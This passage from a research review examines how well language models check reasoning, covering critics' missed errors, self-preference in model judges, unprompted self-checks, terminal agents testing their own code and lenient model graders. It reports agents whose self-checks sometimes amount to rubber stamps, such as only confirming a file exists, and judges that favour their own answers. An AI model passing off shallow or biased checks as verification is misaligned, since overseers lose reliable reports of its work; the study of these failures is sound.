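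The correct sum doesn't help because the model works it out only after these heads have compared the written numbers. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the heads do their comparison in the lower and middle ones. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the correct sum (13 for 5 + 8) from the hidden states, and it succeeded only in the higher layers.

To test this explanation, the researchers copied the hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the correct sum is available, and added it to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on pairs with matching wrong numbers rose by about 81 points, with no marked decline on the other errors. The model could evidently use the sum in its check if the sum was available early enough.

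The experiment covers only single-digit additions and models with fewer than four billion parameters. The models also had to answer without writing anything first. A critic that writes "5 + 8 = 13" turns the sum into text, which the early layers can read when the model produces its verdict. This may partly explain why recalculating a step works better than restating it, though Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test written critiques.

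### Hiding the step from the critic

Within months of the original claim, *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reported the opposite for some of the same data. Its prompt has two stages. In the first, the model sees the problem and the earlier steps, and writes down which concepts, approach and calculations the next step should contain. In the second, it sees the actual step and compares it with what it wrote.

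On the arithmetic part of BIG-Bench Mistake, this raised GPT-4's accuracy at identifying the first error, or saying there was none, from 43% to 83%. On 300 solutions from PRM800K, accuracy rose only from 33% to 45%. The published rates imply that GPT-4 rejected 82% of the wrong PRM800K solutions but correctly located the first error in about 34% of them. On these harder problems, it could often tell that a solution was wrong without finding the first error.

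The researchers also combined both stages in one prompt, so that the model saw the step from the start. The table gives GPT-4's results for whole solutions, with some rates calculated from the published ones:

| | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| **BIG-Bench Mistake, arithmetic** | | |
| Step visible from the start | 65% | 15% |
| Step hidden at first | 63% | 4% |
| **PRM800K** | | |
| Step visible from the start | 62% | 40% |
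| Step hidden at first | 73% | 18% |

Hiding the step cut false approvals by more than half on both datasets, and GPT-4 still passed about as many correct solutions as before, or more. A critic that had merely become stricter would have passed fewer. This supports the suspicion that the model is lenient when re-solving a step partly because it copies from the solution it is checking. But the hidden version also splits the work into two calls, which might help by itself.

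Educational theory probably contributed little to the improvement. SelfCheck, an earlier method that also has the model write its own version of a step and compare the two, reached 81% on the arithmetic problems. When Jiang and colleagues removed the instructions about calculations from their prompt, accuracy on a quarter of those problems fell from 91% to 28%. Removing the instructions about concepts or those about approach lowered it by only about one point each. The model mostly finds arithmetic errors by doing the calculation itself, so on these problems finding an error and correcting it are largely the same work.

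### What newer models have changed

The low scores from 2023 come from models that are several generations old. In 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini found the first error in most of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench, even for olympiad problems. ProcessBench uses different problems from BIG-Bench Mistake, but this result makes it hard to argue that language models in general can't find errors.

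The claim, which was based on older models, nevertheless still appears in recent work. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) calls locating the error "the binding constraint" and cites Tyen and colleagues for it, although its own experiment gives models the error and tests only whether they correct it. Some evidence also suggests that models need less help than the early studies indicated. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that open models often recover from errors planted in their own reasoning as they continue it.

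The way a policy writes its solution can make its errors easier to find. Samanta and colleagues had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write solutions one complete thought at a time instead of as continuous text. The models then located the first error in their own solutions more accurately, and the advantage grew with model size. When an outside check identified wrong answers, going back to the suspected error and trying again improved results by 20–40% over ordinary reasoning. Part of this gain came from the writing format, before any correction. The check also ended the process once the answer was right, so repeated attempts could succeed by luck.

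The prompt can also determine whether a model scores higher at finding errors or at correcting them. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle errors without being told to look for them, scores both abilities. Without an example, GPT-4o got 22 for detection and 26 for accurate correction. With one example in the prompt, it got 84 and 55. When Claude 3.5 reasoned in writing first, its scores for detecting, identifying and correcting errors were all about 82. These results show how easily a prompt can create or remove a gap between the scores, although the benchmark doesn't test step-by-step verification.

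*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to locate errors in wrong solutions and write replacement steps. The model saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. GPT-6.1 Sol then audited a sample of 48 errors. It confirmed 42 of the locations (88%) and accepted the repairs for 33 of those 42 (79%), so correcting errors was, if anything, less reliable than locating them. No human checked these verdicts, and the two models are related, so they may make the same mistakes. The audit also covered only errors that GPT-6 Astra had reported, in solutions already known to be wrong, so it doesn't measure how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed or how often it would approve a wrong solution.

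## Do critics favour solutions like their own? Comparisons across model pairs

If critics often repeat a solution's mistake when checking it, they should be most lenient towards solutions that they or similar models wrote. Several studies in which models judged both their own and others' work report this pattern. But it has at least four possible explanations, some of which don't involve a model preferring its own work.

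### Four explanations and how to separate them

Suppose model A wrote the pen solution, with 84 − 9 = 73, and then approved it as a critic. It could have done so for any of these reasons:

- The writing resembles A's own. A needn't know that it is the author, since familiar wording might be enough.
- A makes the same mistake when it checks the subtraction. It would then approve 73 from any author.
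- A finds this problem hard and tends to approve wrong solutions to it, whatever the mistake. A's own errors all fall on problems that A got wrong, whereas other models' errors include problems that A can solve.
- A is a strong policy, and strong policies make errors that any critic would find hard to catch. When A judges other models, most of the authors are weaker.

Comparing A's verdicts on its own errors with its verdicts on everyone else's mixes all four together. More specific comparisons can separate them:

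| Comparison | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The same mistake in A's wording and in another model's | Style |
| Other models' solutions to one problem, with A's mistake and with a different one | Shared mistakes |
| Other models' wrong solutions to problems that A fails and to problems that A solves | Shared difficulty |
| Wrong solutions to the same problem by stronger and weaker authors | The author's ability |

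### Thirty-seven models as policies and verifiers

Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain to measure the improvement possible from resampling until a verifier approves, compared 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their nine benchmarks cover mathematics, four cover factual or commonsense knowledge, and three cover synthetic tasks such as Sudoku. The verifiers wrote out their reasons before judging each solution as a whole. The prompt described every solution as a student's answer, so models were never told when they were judging their own work.

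The researchers sorted the pairings into self-verification, same-family verification (a large Llama model judging a small one, for example) and cross-family verification. Their main results cover 21 models that had undergone post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason.

Among these models, better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they also approved more of the wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Verifier gain was largest when models checked solutions from other families. It was smallest when they checked their own, and in that setting it didn't increase with solving ability. In all three settings, gains were higher on mathematics, Sudoku and logical satisfiability problems than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

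The differences in gain are hard to interpret because gain also depends on the policy's accuracy. The example verifier from earlier gained 13.5 points with a policy that was right 30% of the time, but would gain only 4.2 points with one that was right 90% of the time. When a strong model judges itself, it is judging a strong policy, while its cross-family average includes many weaker ones. Its gain would therefore be larger across families even if it treated every solution alike.

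The family labels are also imperfect. Lu and colleagues put the base and post-trained versions of a model in different families, and their DeepSeek models are built on Qwen models. Some cross-family pairs are therefore closely related models, which may make the difference between the settings look smaller than it is.

Lu and colleagues also suggest that the gains from self-verification are small because some policies already check their work as they write. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models'. These phrases appeared in only 1–2% of outputs from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and both families gained somewhat from self-verification.

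This explanation is plausible, although a phrase like "wait" doesn't prove that the model checked anything, and a comparison of four families can't rule out other differences between them. The explanation would also account for a high FPR. If a policy has already corrected the errors it can detect, it will probably miss the remaining ones again as a verifier. A small gain from the second check would then partly reflect how well the policy had already corrected its own errors.

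### Strong policies make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how much the ability of the model that wrote a solution matters. They used 15 models, each as both policy and verifier, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. For each problem, they selected eight solutions by each policy, four correct and four wrong where possible. As in the study by Lu and colleagues, the verifiers judged whole solutions, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

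As the policies became stronger, the verifiers' true negative rate fell substantially, while their true positive rate rose only slightly. All the verifiers showed this trend, so strong policies' errors are harder to catch in general, not only for the models that made them.

General problem difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for this result, even though strong policies make most of their errors on hard problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem. Verifiers rejected more correct solutions to hard problems, but their TNR had no consistent relationship with difficulty. However, the third explanation depends on which problems are hard for a particular verifier, and an average over 15 models doesn't identify those.

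Mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of the trend. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, correct solutions marked as wrong make up about a tenth of the apparent errors of a policy that scores 90%, but only about a hundredth for a policy that scores 50%. A verifier that rightly approved these solutions would look more lenient towards the stronger policy.

The ability of the model that wrote a solution affects which policies and verifiers are worth using. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%, since the smaller model's errors were easier to remove. With strong policies, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither added much. A verifier's solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty. It made little difference on easy problems, and on hard ones it helped only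 above a certain threshold.

These findings suggest another explanation for Lu and colleagues' results. In self-verification, a stronger verifier also checks solutions from a stronger model, so its FPR can rise even if it doesn't favour its own work. In cross-family verification, the models writing the solutions stay roughly the same as the verifier improves, so its FPR should fall. The results match both predictions.

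The same problem affects their comparison of Qwen models before and after post-training. Post-training improved solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After post-training, models judging their own solutions rejected fewer correct ones but approved more wrong ones, and verifier gain fell. However, post-training had changed the solutions as well as the verifier. The cross-family comparison isolates the verifier better, because most of the other models that wrote solutions were the same before and after. In that comparison, verification improved, especially for Qwen3.

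### Similar solutions and false approvals

Lu and colleagues also tested whether verifiers approve more errors from policies that write similar solutions. They took the three smallest post-trained models from each of the four families and measured the similarity of every pair. A separate language model turned each solution into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar content. The score for policy P and verifier V is the average cosine similarity of their solutions to the same n problems:

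$$\text{sim}(P,V) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e(p_i)\cdot e(v_i)}{\lVert e(p_i)\rVert\,\lVert e(v_i)\rVert}$$

Here pᵢ and vᵢ are the two models' solutions to problem i, and e maps a solution to its embedding. The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction for every problem.

Twelve models form 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs, counting each direction separately. In both groups, verifiers approved more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more similar. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose in cross-family pairs, but gains in same-family pairs were too small to reveal a strong correlation.

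The score describes a pair of models, not the particular solutions that the verifier approved. It also includes correct solutions, so two strong models may look similar because they usually reach the same right answers. Strong models' errors are also the ones that Zhou, Xu and colleagues would expect to be hard to catch. The correlation could therefore come from the ability of the model that wrote the solution. The pairs also reuse the same twelve models, so they provide less evidence than 132 independent pairs would.

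A second analysis deals with part of this problem. Lu and colleagues measured the probability each verifier assigned to each policy's text, then subtracted the policy's average over all verifiers. This mostly compares different verifiers of the same policy, so the policy's strength can't explain the result. Verifiers that assigned a higher probability to a policy's text again approved more of its errors. Verifier gain fell across families but rose very slightly within them.

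This is better evidence that similarity matters, but some verifiers may assign higher probability to every model's text and also be more lenient towards every model. It also doesn't separate the effect of familiar wording from that of shared mistakes, since a model should assign high probability to both.

### Wrong answers with the author hidden

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how verifiers treat their own errors and other models' errors, controlling for general leniency. It tested six models that answer questions about medical images, such as whether a scan contains a certain finding. The models judged answers rather than chains of reasoning steps. When checking their own work, they approved more than 70% of their wrong answers.

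For the main comparison, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge each one, without naming the author. They then fitted a statistical model to the 122,364 verdicts. In simplified form, the log-odds that verifier V approves an answer by author G are

$$a_V + b_G + c_D + s_V\,[V=G] + \text{question effects}$$

The first term is the verifier's general leniency, the second is how acceptable the author's errors are to all verifiers, and the third is the effect of the dataset. The term s_V applies only when the verifier is also the author, and e raised to the power s_V is an odds ratio, where 1 means the verifier gives no extra approval to its own errors.

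All six odds ratios were above 1, ranging from 2.32 to 8.53. A verifier that approved half of other models' wrong answers to comparable questions would approve about 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest. The author's ability can't explain the result, because the second term accounts for authors whose errors convince every verifier.

A model might also favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues selected 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and measured how much more often each verifier approved its own. The table gives this excess in percentage points, next to the odds ratios from the main comparison:

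| Verifier | Odds ratio, own wrong answers | Excess, wrong answers | Excess, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the excess was 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for correct ones. The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant, but it shrinks to about 3 points without Gemma-4.

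Percentage points may also exaggerate the difference, because verifiers already approve most correct answers and have less room to approve more. Using odds ratios, which account for this, only Gemma-4 and Lingshu had a stronger preference for their own wrong answers than for their own correct ones. No single verifier's result was significant after correction for multiple tests. There is therefore good evidence that these models favour their own answers, but weaker evidence that they favour their own errors in particular.

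Shared mistakes probably explain part of the preference. Jin and colleagues had the models answer some of the questions again without seeing their original wrong answers. The new answers repeated or were compatible with the original error in 76–79% of cases, depending on the analysis, and were right in only 8%. Familiar wording can't have caused the repetition, because the models didn't see their earlier answers. But some questions have only two possible answers, so a model that gets such a question wrong twice will always repeat its error.

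Checking answers against these new ones made verification more lenient. On average across models and datasets, the ordinary check approved 84% of correct answers and 73% of wrong ones, while comparison with a new answer approved 95% and 90%. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 made far fewer false approvals when the step was hidden. GPT-4 could usually do the hidden arithmetic correctly, whereas these models tended to misread the image again. Hiding the original work therefore seems to help only when the critic is likely to do that work correctly on its own.

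Jin and colleagues propose a more specific check, which worked better. The model produces a rival answer, identifies a visible feature that would distinguish the two, and then looks for that feature with both answers hidden. This reduced approvals of wrong answers to 40%, but also reduced approvals of correct ones to 62%.

The main comparison doesn't completely rule out shared difficulty. The statistical model partly accounts for it by letting each verifier's leniency vary by question. But a verifier's own errors occur only on questions it got wrong, while many of the other models' errors occur on questions it got right. A stricter comparison would use only questions the verifier got wrong.

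### Another model's wrong response to the same question

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used this stricter comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which repeated four earlier studies of self-preference, with 16 models and nine datasets. Each judge chose between two whole responses, its own and another model's. When the judge's own response was the worse one, the researchers measured the probability that the judge still chose it. They then replaced it with a third model's response to the same question, which was also wrong or worse, and measured the probability that the judge chose the replacement.

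The question stays the same, so its difficulty for the judge does too. Any remaining preference is the first probability minus the second. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points for the last column:

| Judge and dataset | Chose own worse response | Remaining preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading comprehension** | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 |
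| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 6.5 |
| **Open-ended requests** | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |

A negative number means the judge was more likely to choose the other model's worse response than its own. After the correction, 44% of all the experiments showed no self-preference or a negative one, and half of the reported preferences were no longer statistically significant. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. Its abstract uses the same percentage in a different sense, so the individual results are more reliable than this average.

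Much of what earlier studies called self-preference therefore arose because judges had difficulty with questions they had also failed to answer well. Some self-preference remains, and on open-ended requests the larger Qwen2.5 models show more of it. However, the labels for those requests are less reliable than those for mathematics, because three other language models decided which response was better.

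The comparison doesn't separate style from shared mistakes, because the third model's response may be wrong in a different way. On multiple-choice questions, though, it will often contain the same wrong answer. The judge's agreement with the mistake then raises both probabilities, and the difference between them reflects only what the judge's own wording or reasoning adds. This difference was negative for two of the three reading-comprehension judges.

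Other evidence suggests that knowing who wrote an answer matters little. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) had models judge their own answers immediately after writing them, so the authorship was plain. Their pass rates were similar to those of the same models acting as external judges. Pass rates did change depending on whether the judge could see the reasoning behind the answer.

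Style might still matter even when a critic doesn't recognise its own output. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) names writing style and post-training data as factors in self-preference. It also found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, rated their own responses higher than the reference judgements did. But the reference judgements only establish how good each response is. Without equally poor responses by other models for comparison, the result can't rule out that the questions a model finds hard to answer are also hard for it to judge.

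### What is known about single steps

A critic that favours whole solutions like its own may not favour single steps in the same way. A verifier can approve a whole solution without examining the steps, because the solution reaches the same wrong answer the verifier would. A step-level critic judges smaller claims, and a model that would misread the whole problem may still be able to do each calculation in it. But a familiar style could affect the critic's judgement of every step, including the correct ones.

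Hard2Verify allows a direct comparison because its solutions come from three models that also served as critics. Pandit and colleagues broke down each critic's step-level rates by the model that wrote the solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more likely to approve correct steps in their own solutions. Gemini approved 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's, while GPT-5's rates varied less. Claude Sonnet 4 approved nearly all correct steps from all three models.

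For wrong steps, which model wrote the solution mattered more than whether the critic was judging its own work. All three critics caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest policy, and Claude missed most of the errors in the stronger models' solutions. These results, based on expert labels instead of answer keys, agree with the whole-solution results of Zhou, Xu and colleagues.

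Gemini had its lowest TNR on its own solutions, which Pandit and colleagues connect with earlier findings that models struggle to correct their own mistakes. But GPT-5 also had its lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's errors seem hard for both strong critics to catch, so Gemini's low TNR on its own solutions isn't good evidence that it favours them. The ability of the model that wrote the solutions doesn't fully explain the difference either, because GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct than Gemini did, yet its errors were easier to catch.

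Pandit and colleagues also report that, on most problems, a model's accuracy in judging its own steps was higher than the share of those steps that were correct. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. However, a critic that approved every step would have an accuracy equal to that share, so exceeding it shows only that the critic rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones, which a lenient critic can easily do.

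*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presents the same error either as part of the model's own output or as coming from an outside source, such as a user. Some of the errors are from step-by-step mathematics, taken from PRM800K. Models corrected the error much less often when it appeared in their own output. The average shortfall, called the blind spot, was 64.5%, and even Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

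The result must come from where the error appears, because the text is the same in both cases, which rules out style, a shared mistake, difficulty and the author's ability. One possible reason is that models seldom begin a correction while continuing their own text. Errors from outside prompted 73.6% more phrases that signal a correction on PRM800K problems and 179.5% more on GSM8K problems. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% across fourteen open models.

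This may matter for a policy that checks itself as it writes, but a critic normally receives the solution as external input, even when the same model wrote it. The benchmark also measures whether models correct an error, not whether they approve the faulty step when asked to judge it.

A direct test of whether models favour their own reasoning steps would need expert-labelled errors from several models, with each model judging all of them. ProcessBench already contains such errors from twelve models. Researchers could compare how often each model approves its own first errors with how often it approves other models' first errors on the same problem, then reword the steps to see whether any preference depends on style.

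## Self-checks and graders observed at work

In most of the experiments so far, researchers prompted a critic for a verdict. But reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, also check their own work unprompted, and coding agents test their programs before submitting them. Several studies have recorded how often these checks happen and what they lead to. These researchers usually don't choose the errors, so a low detection rate could mean that the checker is lenient or that the errors are hard to find.

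### Checks partway through a trace

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 traces by three reasoning models and two ordinary ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debate topics. Language models split each trace into short steps and labelled how the steps relate, such as when one corrects another.

On average, a trace contains 19.1 local checks, in which the model re-examines an intermediate step, and 6.1 checks of the final answer. The traces average nearly 200 steps, so most steps get no explicit check.

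When a local check ended in an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps were correct, compared with 84% of their replacements. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% against 5%). Lee and colleagues conclude that local checks are effective. But these figures don't measure how often the model catches wrong steps, because they leave out wrong steps that it checked and kept, or never checked.

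The figures also imply that the grader, Gemini 3 Flash, rated both steps correct in at least 48% of these pairs, although the second step is supposed to correct the first. One possible reason is that the grader missed errors in the original steps. The researchers reviewed a sample of the errors it reported and judged 80% of them at least partly genuine, but that review couldn't reveal errors the grader had missed.

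In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of wrong steps never fed into the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Of 30 unused errors the researchers inspected, the model had abandoned 40% by trying another approach and 33% through a local check.

Models also comment on their own steps in passing. Steps they praised were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps they criticized. The remarks are therefore somewhat informative, but more than a fifth of the praised steps were wrong.

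### Checks after the first answer

Lee and colleagues contrast local checks with final checks, and write that most final checks restate the answer whether or not it is right. They cite two earlier studies for this, but both mainly measure something else. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, and used a language model to mark every point where a possible final answer appeared. They counted the text between one such answer and the next as a reflection.

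Over 90% of reflections kept the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 points.

The 90% figure doesn't measure leniency, because it includes reflections that confirm a right answer, as a good check should. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where the first answer is usually right. The small gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points means that reflection corrected, on balance, fewer than one in eight of the wrong answers. But the model may have rejected some of the other wrong answers without finding the right one.

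One of the two studies that Lee and colleagues cite tests whether a written step affects the answer at all. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects:

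$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}(s)| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}(s)|\right)$$

A step that scores near zero hardly influences the answer. Over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, wrote for MATH problems scored 0.005 or less. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but self-checks can score this low too. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct self-check, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. A correct check can therefore have no effect, which is a different failure from approving an error.

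The other cited study, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing the claim because the researchers planted errors. They took the final write-up of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and shifted the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. They then had the model continue from the word "Alternatively". A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reached the right answer in 28.5% of cases, compared with 94.8% when the numbers were unchanged. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

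Their separate benchmark has an error only in the first step of the reasoning, and accuracy fell by at most 11.4% across eight models. The two tests plant different kinds of error, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models recover more easily from a mistake when the solution isn't yet complete.

### Why an early check may catch more

A check made right after the policy in the pen example writes 84 − 9 = 73 needs to redo and correct only that subtraction. By the end, the policy has multiplied 73 by £2 to get £146, which is consistent with the mistake. A check that only compares the written numbers, as the small models studied by Bertolazzi and colleagues tended to do, would then find nothing wrong.

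Local checks also come first, so most errors left for the final check are ones the model has already missed. A policy may also be more likely to start an unprompted check when something seems wrong, whereas a critic has to judge every solution it receives. Unprompted checks would then find more errors because they concentrate on doubtful steps. Lu and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" in different model families and found that the frequency of checking varies widely too. None of these studies compares local checks with final verdicts on the same errors, so it's unclear how much each reason contributes.

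### Agents that test their own work

A terminal agent is a language model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. It can run its own program and see what happens, whereas a critic of mathematical steps usually has only the text. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well ten agents caught their own errors on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks:

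1. Each agent attempted every task three times.
2. Three language models read the record of each attempt. They marked the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution, and whether the agent's next checks exposed a fault in it.
3. The researchers replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to that point and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result.
4. They compared the grader's verdict with the outcome of the agent's own checks.

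The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. Their checks passed 90.3% of the correct solutions but caught only 61.4% of the wrong ones. Because only 31.9% of the first solutions were correct, just 51.5% of those that passed were correct. The verifier gain, which is the difference between these two percentages, was about 20 points.

The table gives results for seven of the ten agents:

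| | First solution correct | Wrong solutions exposed | Precision of passes | Exposed errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
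| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% |

The last four agents in the table had the best first solutions of the ten but exposed only 49–58% of their own errors. The other six exposed 63–72%. This fits the finding by Zhou, Xu and colleagues that strong policies make errors that are harder to catch. But each agent checked only its own work, so its skill as a checker can't be separated from the difficulty of its errors.

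A pass in this study doesn't always mean that the agent tested its solution properly. The annotation rules counted a check as a pass even if the agent only confirmed that a file existed. Some passes were therefore probably rubber stamps, since the check couldn't have revealed the fault. The rules also counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it at first, so the agents may have noticed fewer than 61.4% of their errors at that stage.

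The agents' final accuracy was 57.3%, about 25 points higher than for their first solutions. The published rates imply that fixing errors that the first checks exposed accounts for only about 18 of those points, so agents must also have fixed some wrong solutions that had passed those checks.

The annotations add some uncertainty. On 20 human-reviewed attempts, the three annotating models got every label right in only 77–87% of cases, although the researchers mostly relied on majority votes.

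To improve checking and repair, Luo and colleagues had a smaller model write the first solution and a stronger one, GLM-5.2, check and repair it. They then trained the smaller model only on GLM-5.2's part. Across three Qwen3.5 models, the share of tasks solved rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, 4 to 9 points more than with training on complete demonstrations by GLM-5.2.

About 5.5 points of the average gain came from better first solutions, before any of the checks that the study measures. The other 7.2 points came afterwards, but they could reflect better repairs as well as better detection. The training made the agents more successful, but these figures don't establish that it made their checks less lenient.

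### Model graders compared with stricter checks

Language models also supplied some of the labels in *ReasoningFlow* and the terminal-agent study, so the measurements can be wrong too if those models graded leniently. To avoid this problem, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, used a program instead of a language model to grade answers to mathematics problems and to the intermediate goals within them. The program tests whether an answer is algebraically equivalent to the correct one.

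They also audited 400 responses, comparing the program's verdicts with those of a model judge. The two reportedly disagreed on 59 responses, about 15%, and in every case the judge approved an answer that the program rejected. If the program's own approvals were right, 15% is an upper bound on the share of responses the judge wrongly approved, because a strict program can reject a correct answer for its format. A false positive rate would count only the wrong answers in the denominator, so this figure doesn't measure it.

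Such mistaken rejections seem to matter in this study. The largest category of failure covered 33–48% of problems, depending on the model tested. After the researchers removed problems that another language model had flagged as grading errors, it covered 24–37%. The corrected figures still depend on that model's judgement, which could have been too generous.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) examines how models judge explanations of security flaws in programs. In the paper's example, a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it. A model correctly reports this type of flaw but names the wrong place, because a misleading comment suggests that an earlier command has already released the memory. The same comment misleads the judge, which approves the explanation.

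Their alternative, VERA, has the first model fill in a structured record instead of writing prose. The record lists the relevant pointers (references to places in memory), every operation on them, and how each operation changes their state. Ordinary programs check most of these claims against the code, and a language model checks only those that need interpretation.

A judge that assessed each explanation as a whole reportedly missed the error in 86.8% of the records where VERA found one. That would make the judge about as lenient as Llama-3.3-70B was towards wrong solutions on Hard2Verify. The abstract's statement that VERA exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that free-form judging misses reportedly refers to this result, though it could be read as VERA's success rate on the judge's misses.

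However, this comparison uses VERA's findings as the reference. The judge was right to pass any sound explanations that VERA flagged, and errors that both methods missed aren't counted. The two may also apply different standards, since a judge of the whole explanation might pass one with a misplaced detail if its conclusion is right. The paper's other figures also call for some caution. According to the text, models called both the flawed and the repaired version of a function vulnerable in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest rate in the table is 58%.

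When the models in this study judged code, four of them reported a flaw in 38–74% of functions that programmers had already repaired. A model that is lenient towards an explanation may therefore still be strict about the code it describes, and neither result necessarily applies to mathematical steps.

Hu and colleagues also test judges by automatically planting errors in the structured records. This avoids using VERA's own findings as the reference, but the errors are artificial, as they are in PRMBench.

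## Training a separate verifier

Prompts and changes to hidden states can make a critic stricter without changing its weights. A developer can also train a separate verifier, whose weights differ from the policy's. This can reduce leniency, but training can also cause it.

### Training data that is mostly correct

Agrawal and colleagues argue that PRMs trained on data such as PRM800K learn to approve too many steps, because 73.1% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of its full solutions are. Developers usually train discriminative PRMs with cross-entropy loss, which treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question and penalises the PRM for giving the right label a low probability.

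A PRM that can't tell correct steps from wrong ones at all minimises this loss by giving every step a score of 0.73, so with a threshold of 0.5 it approves them all. A PRM with some ability to tell them apart starts from the same odds, so a step has to look about 2.7 times as typical of wrong steps as of correct ones before its score falls below 0.5.

Having more correct than wrong steps in the training data doesn't fully explain the leniency. If it did, a higher threshold or equal numbers of each would solve the problem. But when Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on equal numbers of each, using the ordinary loss, its FPR on PRMBench only fell from 69.3% to 67.0%. PRM800K's proportions also don't describe this PRM's original training data, whose labels, according to Khalifa and colleagues, came from language-model judges and from estimates of how often a step leads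 to a right answer.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, varied the proportion of correct solutions in the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,000 written critiques and measured how well it identified the first error in a solution. Its F1 score was 41.0 when a quarter of the critiqued solutions were correct and 38.1 when three quarters were. The drop fits the argument, but it is small.

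### Scoring steps in pairs

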